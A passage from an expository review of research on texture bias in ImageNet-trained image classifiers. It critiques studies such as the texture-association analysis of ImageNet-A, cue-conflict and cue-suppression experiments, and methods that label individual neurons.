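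The final collection has 246,285 pictures. The TAV study used 362,880 pictures in the same 56 texture classes, evidently from an earlier version. ResNet-50 gave more than 25,000 of these 362,880 an object name with over 96% confidence, where confidence is the softmax probability of the chosen class. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign of how strongly networks respond to texture. That is a large number of near-certain answers for pictures meant to contain no objects, but only about 7% of the total. A probability near 1 means only that every other class scored much lower, which can happen even when the picture is unlike anything in the training set.

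The strongest texture-class pairs on ResNet-50 include waffled pictures with "waffle iron", knitted pictures with "cardigan" and grid pictures with "window screen". Checkered, perforated and crosshatched pictures, which also have regular patterns, are paired with "window screen" too.

The most frequent label for the striped photographs was "zebra", but the generated striped pictures score highest with "chime", "solar dish" and "radiator", which all have parallel bars or lines. Real zebras and tigers among the photographs would explain the difference, although the TAV also ranks pairs differently from the effect size. The generated pictures also contain some objects. A convincing picture of a feathered texture shows feathers, and "goldfinch" and "macaw" are among the classes most strongly associated with that texture.

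### Texture labels inferred from predictions

To find out whether textures also matter in ordinary photographs, Hoak and colleagues needed to know which texture each photograph contains. They inferred it from the classifier's own output. For each texture, the TAV scores form a list of 1,000 numbers, one per object. For each photograph, softmax gives another list of 1,000 numbers. The method, called Texture Identification or TID, compares the photograph's list with each texture's list and picks the closest:

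TID(x) = the texture i with the largest p(x) · TAV(i) / (‖p(x)‖ ‖TAV(i)‖)

Here p(x) is the photograph's list of probabilities and TAV(i) is the list for texture i. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when no object has a nonzero probability in both. If the invented classifier above gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for object 1 and 0.1 for object 2, the similarity is about 0.997 with texture A and 0.13 with texture B. The method therefore labels the photograph as texture A, whatever pattern is visible in it.

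Ten graduate students in computer science each checked these labels on 200 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. For every photograph, they chose among four textures, one from the TID and three picked at random. They chose the TID's texture 61% of the time, against 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". In several photographs of coiled snakes, the students chose "swirly" while the TID's label was "flecked". Hoak and colleagues suggest that the students judged the shape of the body while the TID's label reflected the pattern of the scales.

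The 61% figure is well above chance, but the instructions weaken it as evidence. Participants could name more than one texture, which makes agreement by luck more likely. If they saw no texture, they were to choose the most probable one given the other information in the picture, which could include the object.

The choice of photographs is a larger problem, because ResNet-50 classifies most validation images correctly. If it recognises a long-haired dog by its head, and the TID then assigns "hairy" because of the predicted class, a student will agree with the label even though it didn't come from the fur. A check on misclassified photographs would show whether the TID detects the texture in the picture or only assigns the texture that usually goes with the predicted class. This matters most for ImageNet-A, but the students saw no photographs from that collection.

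### Accuracy with and without the dominant texture

Using texture labels for every validation image, Hoak and colleagues identified each class's most common texture, which they called its dominant texture. The networks classified images with their class's dominant texture more accurately than the rest, by up to 66% according to the paper's introduction and 67% according to its results, apparently in percentage points. These are the largest gaps among eight networks and are not specific to ResNet-50. For ResNet-50, the correlation between a texture's frequency within a class and the network's accuracy on the images with that texture was 0.63.

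Confidence followed the same pattern, with a gap of up to 40%. For this comparison, Hoak and colleagues grouped the images by predicted class rather than by true class. They conclude that a confident, accurate prediction requires the texture associated with the class.

However, the method could produce such a gap even if texture did not affect the network's decisions. Suppose a network assigns a photograph to one class with probability 1 and gives every other class 0. The photograph's similarity to a texture then depends only on that texture's scores and the predicted class, so all photographs assigned to that class with probability 1 receive the same texture label.

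Suppose a class has 50 images, and the network recognises 40 of them with certainty. All 40 receive the same texture label, which becomes the dominant one. The network assigns the other ten to other classes with equal certainty, and two of those assignments happen to lead to the dominant texture label as well. Accuracy is then 40 out of 42, or 95%, for images with the dominant label and 0 out of 8 for those without it. This gap of 95 percentage points arises without anyone examining the textures in the images.

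Real predictions are seldom so certain, and the remaining probabilities can change which texture is closest, so the prediction only partly determines the texture label. In all eight networks, texture labels varied less within a predicted class than within a true class. For ResNet-50, images with the same prediction had an average of 2.53 different texture labels, compared with 3.42 for images with the same true label. This difference would appear if the texture label were looked up from the prediction, but also if the network chose its answers by texture, so the TID alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

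### The texture argument about ImageNet-A

The paper uses the same method to support its most prominent claim, that texture bias (a tendency to rely on texture more than on shape) explains the errors on ImageNet-A. Hoak and colleagues began by observing that many ImageNet-A photographs are heavily textured and that those with the same wrong label often look alike. For example, they show a group of unrelated objects with similar patterns, all of which ResNet-50 labeled "honeycomb".

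For each photograph in ImageNet-A, they compared the texture from the TID with the dominant textures of the true class and the predicted class. More than 90% of the photographs did not match the texture of their true class. In up to 60%, depending on the network, the texture matched the predicted class instead. They conclude that a texture from another class causes the confident mistakes.

The texture label could differ from the true class more than 90% of the time even if the network ignored texture. ResNet-50 misclassified every photograph because the collection was built from its errors. If the texture label follows the prediction, it will match the true class only when the predicted and true classes share a dominant texture. With 56 textures and 1,000 classes, each texture is shared by about 18 classes on average, so two classes picked at random would share one about 2% of the time, and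 the mismatch rate would be about 98%. The expected rate would be lower if some textures dominated many more classes than others, or if the network mostly confused similar classes. Still, a rate above 90% is about what wrong answers from any cause would produce.

Hoak and colleagues reason that when a network confuses two similar classes, such as great white shark and tiger shark, both should have the same texture. They take the rarity of such matches as a sign that ImageNet-A contains a more serious kind of error. But the matches are rare partly because Hendrycks and colleagues, when choosing the photographs, picked classes for which a confusion would be glaring.

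The match with the predicted class is built in more directly, because both textures being compared depend on the same prediction. The photograph's texture comes from its class probabilities, and the comparison texture is the most frequent TID label among validation images with that predicted class. If predictions were fully certain, the two would always agree. Unrelated labels, which would match 2% of the time, are therefore the wrong baseline for the 60% figure. If over 90% of the photographs fail to match their true class and at most 60% match only the predicted one, then roughly 30% or more match neither, and the proposed explanation does not fit those photographs on the paper's own measure.

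A breakdown by class has the same weakness. Hoak and colleagues counted only photographs that matched either the true class or the predicted class, but not both. For over 99% of the true classes, more photographs matched the predicted class. The one exception was "oystercatcher", which had a single photograph that the network classified with only 12% confidence. The lookup account predicts an exception at low confidence, because the texture label can differ from the predicted class's usual one when the probability is spread over many classes.

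Hoak and colleagues also measured how similar each photograph's class probabilities were to those of its best-matching texture. The average similarity was higher for ImageNet-A than for the validation set in all eight networks. They infer that the ImageNet-A photographs are more textured. A more cautious reading is that the networks give these photographs higher probabilities for classes they also assign to texture pictures, such as "honeycomb". The texture explanation predicts this and the method does not guarantee it, so this result is less circular than the others. However, the averages are low, at most about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. Less certain predictions might also raise the similarity, because moderate probabilities spread over many classes overlap with those of more textures.

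Hendrycks and colleagues, who didn't use the TID, also thought that networks rely too heavily on colour and texture, based on photographs of dragonflies in the collection. Another of their examples is harder to explain by texture alone. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class jumped between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", among others, even though the water and the animal's skin presumably changed little.

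### Evidence from independent texture labels

To avoid this circularity, people could label the texture of each photograph without knowing the network's prediction. Suppose they found mesh in 40 of 100 dragonfly photographs, and the network classified 12 of those 40 as "window screen" but only 1 of the other 60. That would be a real association between visible mesh and a wrong prediction, and the true class could not explain it because every photograph shows a dragonfly. If the two rates were about equal, the apparent match would be an artefact of the method. The test would also need correctly classified photographs, since misclassified ones alone cannot show whether mesh makes errors more likely.

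A separate network trained to recognise textures could do the same job on a larger scale. Hoak and colleagues decided against this because another network might add its own biases and because they wanted to know how the classifier itself interprets textures. These are good reasons to use the TID to describe a classifier, but not to test what caused its mistakes, because that test requires a label that the mistakes cannot influence.

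A classifier may group textures differently from people, even if it resembles biological vision in how it recognises objects. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) tested several popular networks on the Describable Textures Dataset, whose pictures are labelled by people. It represented each picture by a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together, regardless of where in the picture. It then measured how well these tables grouped the pictures by label. The results had no correlation with the networks' scores on Brain-Score, which tests how closely a network resembles biological vision in recognising objects.

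There seems to be no published reply to the ImageNet-A analysis, and later papers from the same group repeat its conclusion without testing it again. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) cite texture bias as a major cause of errors on photographs like those in ImageNet-A, but they compared 118 networks on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes rather than on such photographs.

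*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared many trained networks on a range of tests that included ImageNet-A. None of the three biases it measured, including texture bias, correlated with performance across the whole range. This is indirect evidence that reliance on texture is not the main cause of such failures, because if it were, networks with a weaker texture bias should generally cope better with unfamiliar images. The result does not rule out a link with ImageNet-A in particular. A network's overall preference for texture is also a crude guide to individual mistakes, since a network could rely mostly on shape and still classify every grid as a "window screen".

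## Texture as sufficient for a prediction and as necessary for it

The phrase "texture bias" covers three separate claims. The sufficiency claim is that texture alone can make a network predict a class. The necessity claim is that a network cannot recognise objects without their texture. The preference claim is that a network classifies by texture when texture and shape indicate different classes.

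An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose that in a volleyball photograph the shapes of the ball and players add 6 to the "volleyball" score and the mesh of the net adds 3. A dog's shape adds 6 to the score of a dog class. In pictures without a dog, the highest score for any class other than "volleyball" is 2.

| Picture | "Volleyball" score | Strongest other class | Answer |
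|---|---|---|---|
| Volleyball match | 9 | 2 | volleyball |
| Volleyball match without texture | 6 | 2 | volleyball |
| Wire fence alone | 3 | 2 | volleyball |
| Dog in front of the fence | 3 | 6 | dog |

Mesh is sufficient for this network to predict "volleyball", even when the image shows only a bare fence, but it is neither necessary nor preferred. Researchers who tested only necessity and preference would miss this error and conclude that the network recognises objects by shape.

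A texture therefore only has to be sufficient for a prediction to cause a false positive. If the picture also shows an object from one of the network's classes, the texture must outweigh that object too, as the fence would here if it filled enough of the frame to add more than 6. The texture has to outweigh the object only in that picture, so the network does not need a general preference for texture.

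### Texture against shape in one picture

The best-known evidence for a preference for texture over shape comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of them for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. A bottle has little texture, so a "bottle texture" showed many bottles side by side.

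They combined the pictures by style transfer. It adjusts an image until a network's activations resemble those for the object photograph and its Gram matrices, which record which channels are active together, resemble those for the texture picture. They used 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck, and made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In one well-known image, a cat has elephant skin, and ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

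Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories and calculated:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Another ten people, who were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category, still showed a substantial shape bias.

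Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But those pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the failures could reflect unfamiliarity as much as missing texture. They designed cue-conflict images to avoid that problem.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network naming 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one naming 80% and 20%. They also had 22 people label both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images, and these people named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Some of the human shape bias may therefore come from textures that people could not identify.

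Burgert and colleagues raise three objections of their own:

- The texture often brings other cues with it, including colours and pieces of contour. In an image of a boat with a chair texture, parts of chairs remain visible.
- The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.
- The texture also covers the background, which, as noted earlier, strengthens the evidence for the texture's class.

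The background objection is the most serious, and researchers had already tested it.

### How much the background contributes

In an appendix to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on altered versions of the cue-conflict images. They changed only the test images and left the network alone. They report the shape bias and the percentage of images that the network named by either shape or texture. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images that received each kind of answer:

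| Version of the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Landscape in the background | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

With a white background, the same network's labels went from mostly matching the texture to mostly matching the shape, and more than half of its original texture labels disappeared. The white background probably caused some of this change by making the object's outline stand out, but a landscape background reduced the texture labels almost as much. When Wolff and Wolff faded the original background back in, texture preference rose linearly with the background's strength.

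The results for the smallest objects illustrate Kim and colleagues' criticism of ratios. Shrinking the object from 50% to 25% raised the shape bias slightly, even though the network identified fewer shapes correctly, because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Wolff and Wolff found a similar effect of size in networks that they trained on artificial images. Each class combined two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. When shown features from different classes together, the networks generally favoured those with more pixels, whether they were shapes, textures or colours. Swapping the large and small features reversed these preferences. A feature had less influence if its colour varied during training or if it was missing from some of its class's training images.

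The textured background is a flaw in a test of preference, but it makes the original images more relevant to false positives. When the network names an object after the large area of texture behind it, the result is close to the case of the dog and the fence. The comparison is imperfect because a "clock texture" can contain recognisable clocks.

### People and networks when only the object has texture

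A newer experiment avoids the background problem by putting the texture only on the object. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) covered 100 3D models of objects in ten categories, such as elephant, butterfly, mug and phone, with each of 100 textures and rendered them from 12 angles on a black background. One set of 120,000 images showed flat, textured silhouettes. A second set kept the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another.

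They tested 125 students and five networks, three of them versions of ResNet-50. These are the average results:

| | People, flat | Networks, flat | People, shaded | Networks, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the shape | 87% | 35% | 92% | 46% |
| Named the texture | 56% | 27% | 58% | 19% |

The human figures for shape and texture come from separate tasks, in which Cutler and colleagues told participants which of the two to name. The networks gave one answer per image, which could match the shape, the texture or neither, so a network that named the texture could not also name the shape. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, they would reach only about 61% on the flat images, compared with 87% for humans.

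The standard ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, had a texture bias of 44% on the flat images and 31% on the shaded ones, so it named shapes more often than textures, the reverse of the 2018 result. The smaller area of texture is a likely reason, but the two experiments also used different objects and textures. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture on a white background than when they used style transfer.

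These participants answered by pressing keys, without the silhouette icons, and they also kept their advantage for shape. The icons may have exaggerated the human preference for shape in 2018, but they probably did not create it.

Cutler and colleagues then asked whether networks fail to detect shape or give it too little weight. They retrained only the last layer of one of the five networks, a vision transformer (ViT), to classify the shaded objects by shape. The network's accuracy on these images rose from 62% to about 98%. The earlier layers had not changed, so their neurons must already have carried enough information about shape. The retraining had used most of the test images, but accuracy was similarly high on held-back images. The held-back images showed the same 100 models, so the result may not extend to other objects.

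### Removing texture or shape

Burgert and colleagues tested what a network needs to recognise an ordinary photograph, which cue-conflict experiments cannot show. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths out small differences in brightness and colour but mostly keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by dividing each image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts global shape (the outline), while a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape (the parts). They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

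Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of a given photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy relative to the unaltered photographs, for people and for a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way:

| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% |
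| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% |

ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Some newer networks lose far less accuracy when local shape is disrupted.

Two choices in the experiment affect these numbers. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and such photographs may tolerate a mild loss of information better than others. They also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the gap remained large, with ResNet-50 scoring 84% without texture and 36% with local shape disrupted.

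In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, texture appeared more important. On average, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% with local shape disrupted, on a scale where random guessing counts as zero. Smoothing may have reduced accuracy more in this test because it required finer distinctions. Telling two breeds of dog apart can depend on their coats, while recognising a dog usually does not. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape include "zebra", "spider's web", "stone wall" and "guacamole". The zebra and spider's web results fit the strong associations with striped and cobwebbed pictures described earlier.

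### Whether the filters isolate a single cue

One objection to these results is that the smoothing filter leaves much of the texture in place. Burgert and colleagues found that about 52% of the fine variation remained after filtering, along with 80% of the edge structure. An ordinary blur removed more texture but also damaged more of the edges. The researchers acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely without affecting others.

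This is a particular problem for mesh, because a dark wire against bright grass has strong edges, which a bilateral filter tends to preserve. ResNet-50's 80% therefore shows that the model can do without much of the fine surface detail in a photograph, but not what would happen if every grid and net were removed.

Besides removing shape, shuffling creates straight edges between mismatched squares, and networks may respond to those edges. To test this, Burgert and colleagues drew similar edges over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The false edges could therefore account for up to about half of the loss, although drawing them also slightly damages the shapes underneath.

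The texture measures could not detect this problem because Burgert and colleagues capped them at the value for the original photograph. Extra fine detail from the new edges would not have raised the score, so an apparently unchanged score rules out a loss of fine detail but not an addition.

Even so, moving the squares causes a large extra loss of 47 percentage points with the 8 × 8 grid and 26 with the 4 × 4 grid. The artefacts make it less certain how much ResNet-50 depends on local shape, but the results are still evidence that it does.

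Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues' suppression test does not fully account for fine texture. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, expecting some of the training methods to increase reliance on shape. Their own test showed this increase, but the suppression test did not. This counts against the suppression test only if those training methods do increase reliance on shape, and the test may instead have shown that some of them don't.

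### A local shape repeated across the background

The two sides also draw the line between texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. They explicitly allow it to contain small shapes, so a wall of bottles counts as texture even though a single bottle is a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape, and repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture.

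A neuron that responds to the crossing of two wires fits both descriptions. A fence contains hundreds of these crossings, so many weak responses can produce a large pooled activation. A network built from such neurons depends on local shape but can still misclassify an image because of a textured background.

The shuffling test would not reveal this weakness. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each square of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. A dog's head 100 pixels wide would be cut into at least nine pieces, but most openings in a fence would stay intact if they were 8 pixels wide. Shuffling would therefore remove much of the evidence for the dog but leave most of the evidence for mesh. The network would score badly on the shuffled dog, and researchers would correctly conclude that it needs local shape to recognise dogs.

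This explanation reconciles the two experiments, but neither recorded the responses of individual neurons. A network could also produce the same results if some of its neurons responded to fine surface detail in the background and others to larger parts of objects.

### Confident answers from very little of the image

Testing sufficiency means removing everything except the cue in question. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer. For an image x and a class c, a set of pixels S is sufficient if:

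f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability the network assigns to class c, τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.9, and x_S is the image with all pixels outside S replaced by a neutral value. To find such a set, a program repeatedly masks the pixels that seem to matter least to the prediction. For ImageNet, it masks pixels in batches, using gradients to estimate which ones matter least.

Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, needed on average only about 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the image's borders. They were concentrated on the plate's outline and the table in a pizza photograph, included bamboo in a picture of a giant panda, and were in the sky in pictures of a traffic light and a street sign. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image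 that contain nothing people would recognise as the object.

The small photographs of CIFAR-10 allowed a more direct comparison between networks and people. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the test images from the 5% of pixels that the program had selected, compared with 95.2% from the full images. Four people shown such images got only 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. The network performed at chance when given random sets of pixels of the same size, so its accuracy depended on which pixels were kept.

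These results show that a network can give a confident answer without a recognisable object, but they are weaker evidence about texture. A plate's outline is a shape, and blue sky is mainly a colour. The remaining pixels are often scattered, and masking so much of an image makes it unlike anything in the training set. The program also searched for pixel sets that kept one particular network confident, and a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of those sets correctly.

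Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are nevertheless real features of the data. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels, a tenth of each image, and these networks reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% for Inception v3 on full images. Some of that accuracy may come from where the selected pixels are in the image. The program chose them to support the class that the original network had predicted, so their positions could indicate that class. A new network might learn to use these positions along with patterns from the photographs.

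On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold tested, so wrong predictions can rest on even less of the image than correct ones. The networks also had lower confidence on the misclassified images, but that should normally make the sets larger, so it cannot explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues tested texture more directly. They chose ten ImageNet categories with distinctive textures, including strawberry, cheetah and honeycomb, and ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and clock. They made the texture pictures by cropping patches from inside an object, away from its outline, and rearranging them. They made the shape pictures by drawing the object's contours in white on black. With all 1,000 classes available, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks correctly classified an average of 63% of the texture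 pictures and 46% of the shape pictures.

Kim and colleagues also scored networks by how high they ranked the right class. A picture scores 1 if its class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, and the average over all pictures for a cue measures the network's sensitivity to that cue. ResNet-50's sensitivity to texture made up 0.49 of its combined sensitivity to texture and shape, compared with a texture bias of 0.77 on the old cue-conflict images. Texture and shape never compete within one of the new pictures, so the 0.49, which Kim and colleagues call a preference, compares how well the network can use each cue alone.

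The 63% is probably higher than it would be for most classes, because the researchers chose objects that people can recognise by texture. It also measures only correct answers, such as "cheetah" for a patch of cheetah fur. The test included no pictures of other objects with the same texture, such as a cheetah-print cushion, for which "cheetah" would be a false positive.

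## How a neuron's response to texture is identified and measured

The experiments described so far tested whole networks, and none of them recorded what single neurons did. When people say that a neuron "detects mesh", they may mean that it responds to mesh, that it prefers mesh to other inputs, that it responds to nothing else, or only that some labelling method has given it the word "mesh". Three neurons with invented average activations show how these claims come apart:

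| | Wire mesh | Spider webs | Leaves | Bare wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to mesh, but more strongly to spider webs. Neuron B responds most strongly to mesh, but also responds to webs and leaves. Among these four kinds of picture, Neuron C responds only to mesh, but the labelling method could still label it "fence" if its list of words didn't include "mesh".

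An input can cause a false positive even if the neuron responds more strongly to something else. In the volleyball example, the neuron responded more strongly to the net (3.0) than to the fence (1.5), but the fence still changed the answer. A researcher who knows which input activates a neuron most therefore learns little about the errors it might cause.

A neuron can strongly prefer one thing and still respond to many others. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded the responses of neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 721,536 ImageNet photographs. For one neuron, 59 of the 60 photographs with the highest activations showed monarch butterflies. An earlier study had called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same thing, and this neuron is well above that threshold.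 But 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs did not activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else. They measured this with informedness, the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other pictures above it. The best value was 0.82 out of 1, yet about 99% of the pictures above that threshold showed something other than a monarch. Both figures can be right because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the collection. If 94% of the monarchs and 12% of the other pictures exceeded the threshold, that would be about 1,170 monarchs and 86,000 other pictures. The 99% therefore reflects the rarity of monarchs as much as the neuron's behaviour. The study also used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, which leaves out pictures in which such a neuron may have contributed to a mistake.

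### Network Dissection

Looking through the images that activate a neuron most is slow, and two people may describe the same images differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) automated the task by comparing each neuron's activation maps with regions that people had labelled. Its dataset, Broden, combines several older datasets and covers more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, colours and the 47 textures of the Describable Textures Dataset. Most object and part labels mark exact pixels, while texture labels always cover the whole image.

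The method works as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and keep the neuron's activation map for each.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the marked regions and select the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the selected area with the marked region for each concept, using the intersection over union (IoU).
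5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

For neuron k and concept c, the score is:

IoU(k,c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the area the neuron selects in a picture, and L is the area that people marked. The numerator is the total area in both M and L, and the denominator is the total area in at least one of them. The score is 1 when M and L match perfectly.

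As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 5,000 texture pictures of equal size, 100 of them labelled "grid". The neuron selects 10% of the area of the grid pictures and 0.6% of the area of the others. The overlap is 10 pictures' worth of area. The neuron also selects about 30 pictures' worth from the others, so the union is about 100 + 30 = 130, and the IoU is 10/130, or about 0.08.

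This neuron would get the label "grid" with a score twice the required minimum, even though it stays below the threshold on 90% of the grid area and three quarters of the area where it exceeds the threshold is not grid. The association is still real, since a neuron that exceeded the threshold on a random 0.5% of every picture would score only about 0.004.

Scores of this size are common for real neurons. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Bau and colleagues developed the method, publishes lists of labelled neurons. One list covers the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on both ImageNet and a collection of scenes. These are some of its texture neurons:

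| Neuron | Label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | zigzagged | 0.21 |
| 16 | chequered | 0.13 |
| 201 | perforated | 0.10 |
| 247 | honeycombed | 0.09 |
| 304 | grid | 0.07 |
| 225 | meshed | 0.06 |

At least eight neurons in this layer have the label "grid", so the label doesn't identify a single neuron. Neurons with that label also occur near the end of a network. In a second list from MIT CSAIL, neurons 78 and 242 in the fifth convolutional layer of a scene classifier are labeled "grid", each with an IoU of 0.07.

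Most pictures in Broden have no texture label, so Bau and colleagues compute a texture's IoU only on the pictures that have one. These scores therefore don't measure how a neuron responds to texture in the other pictures, such as a fence behind a dog. A "grid" neuron would get the same grid score whether it responded strongly to every fence in Broden's street scenes or to none of them.

The 0.5% threshold has a similar effect because it discards moderate activations. In the volleyball example, a threshold between 1.5 and 3.0 would keep the net and remove the fence entirely.

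A neuron's label can also be inconsistent with other measures of the same neuron. Gale and colleagues examined the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, pictures of buses activated these neurons more than other pictures did, but none of the three met the 75% rule for top images. The comparison is partly unfair because Network Dissection scores regions of a picture, while Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's single label per photograph, so a bus in the background of a photograph labeled as another class counted as an error.

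### Labels in words

Network Dissection can only assign labels that people have already marked in thousands of pictures. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how later methods removed that restriction in stages. MILAN uses a captioning program, trained on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons, to write a phrase based on the 15 images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to find the entry in a word list that best matches a neuron's activations, so nobody has to mark any pictures.

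Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions the images that most activate a neuron and uses a language model to suggest labels for what the captions have in common. It then generates new pictures for each label and checks which pictures activate the neuron most. The new pictures help separate features that always occur together in the original photographs. If every net in the collection hangs in a sports hall, a generated picture of a net on a beach can show whether the neuron responds to the net or the hall.

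*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a search. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score well for the neuron and five picked at random. A language model reads the names and their scores and proposes a new label. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader term that covers the best labels. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

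Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a picture generated from the label activates the neuron more than a control picture does. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. For a quarter of the neurons, the winning label came from the language model and was not in the starting vocabulary.

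The gain was much smaller on a test that used no generated pictures. It measures the correlation between a neuron's activation on each ordinary photograph and how well that photograph matches the neuron's label, as scored by a model similar to CLIP. The average correlation was about 0.05 for LINE and about 0.04 for Describe-and-Dissect. So although LINE's labels describe pictures that excite a neuron, they predict very little of how its activation varies from one photograph to the next.

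### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A good label should cover everything that activates the neuron and nothing else. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the first three. They score four possible labels:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
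|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images measures only the first of these shares, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". The second share alone does not distinguish "dog" from "pet". The IoU, computed here on whole images, is lower when a label is too broad or too narrow. Researchers disagree about which of the two shares to call precision and which to call recall.

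Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on real neurons by randomly deleting half of a correct label's positive examples, or by adding as many wrong ones. A sound measure's score should drop in both cases. Only five measures, including IoU and correlation, did this reliably. The top-image check's score never dropped when they added wrong examples.

The two main measures in the LINE study, AUC and the difference in average activation, often did not drop when examples were missing, so they can score overly narrow labels too highly. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure passes all the checks, which is why they added the correlation test.

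A label that is too narrow does the most harm when diagnosing texture errors. Suppose a neuron responds to every kind of mesh, but slightly more to volleyball nets than to fences. A search for the highest average activation would produce the label "volleyball net", and people who checked the top images would agree. The label would then omit the fences that cause the false positives.

### Moderate activations

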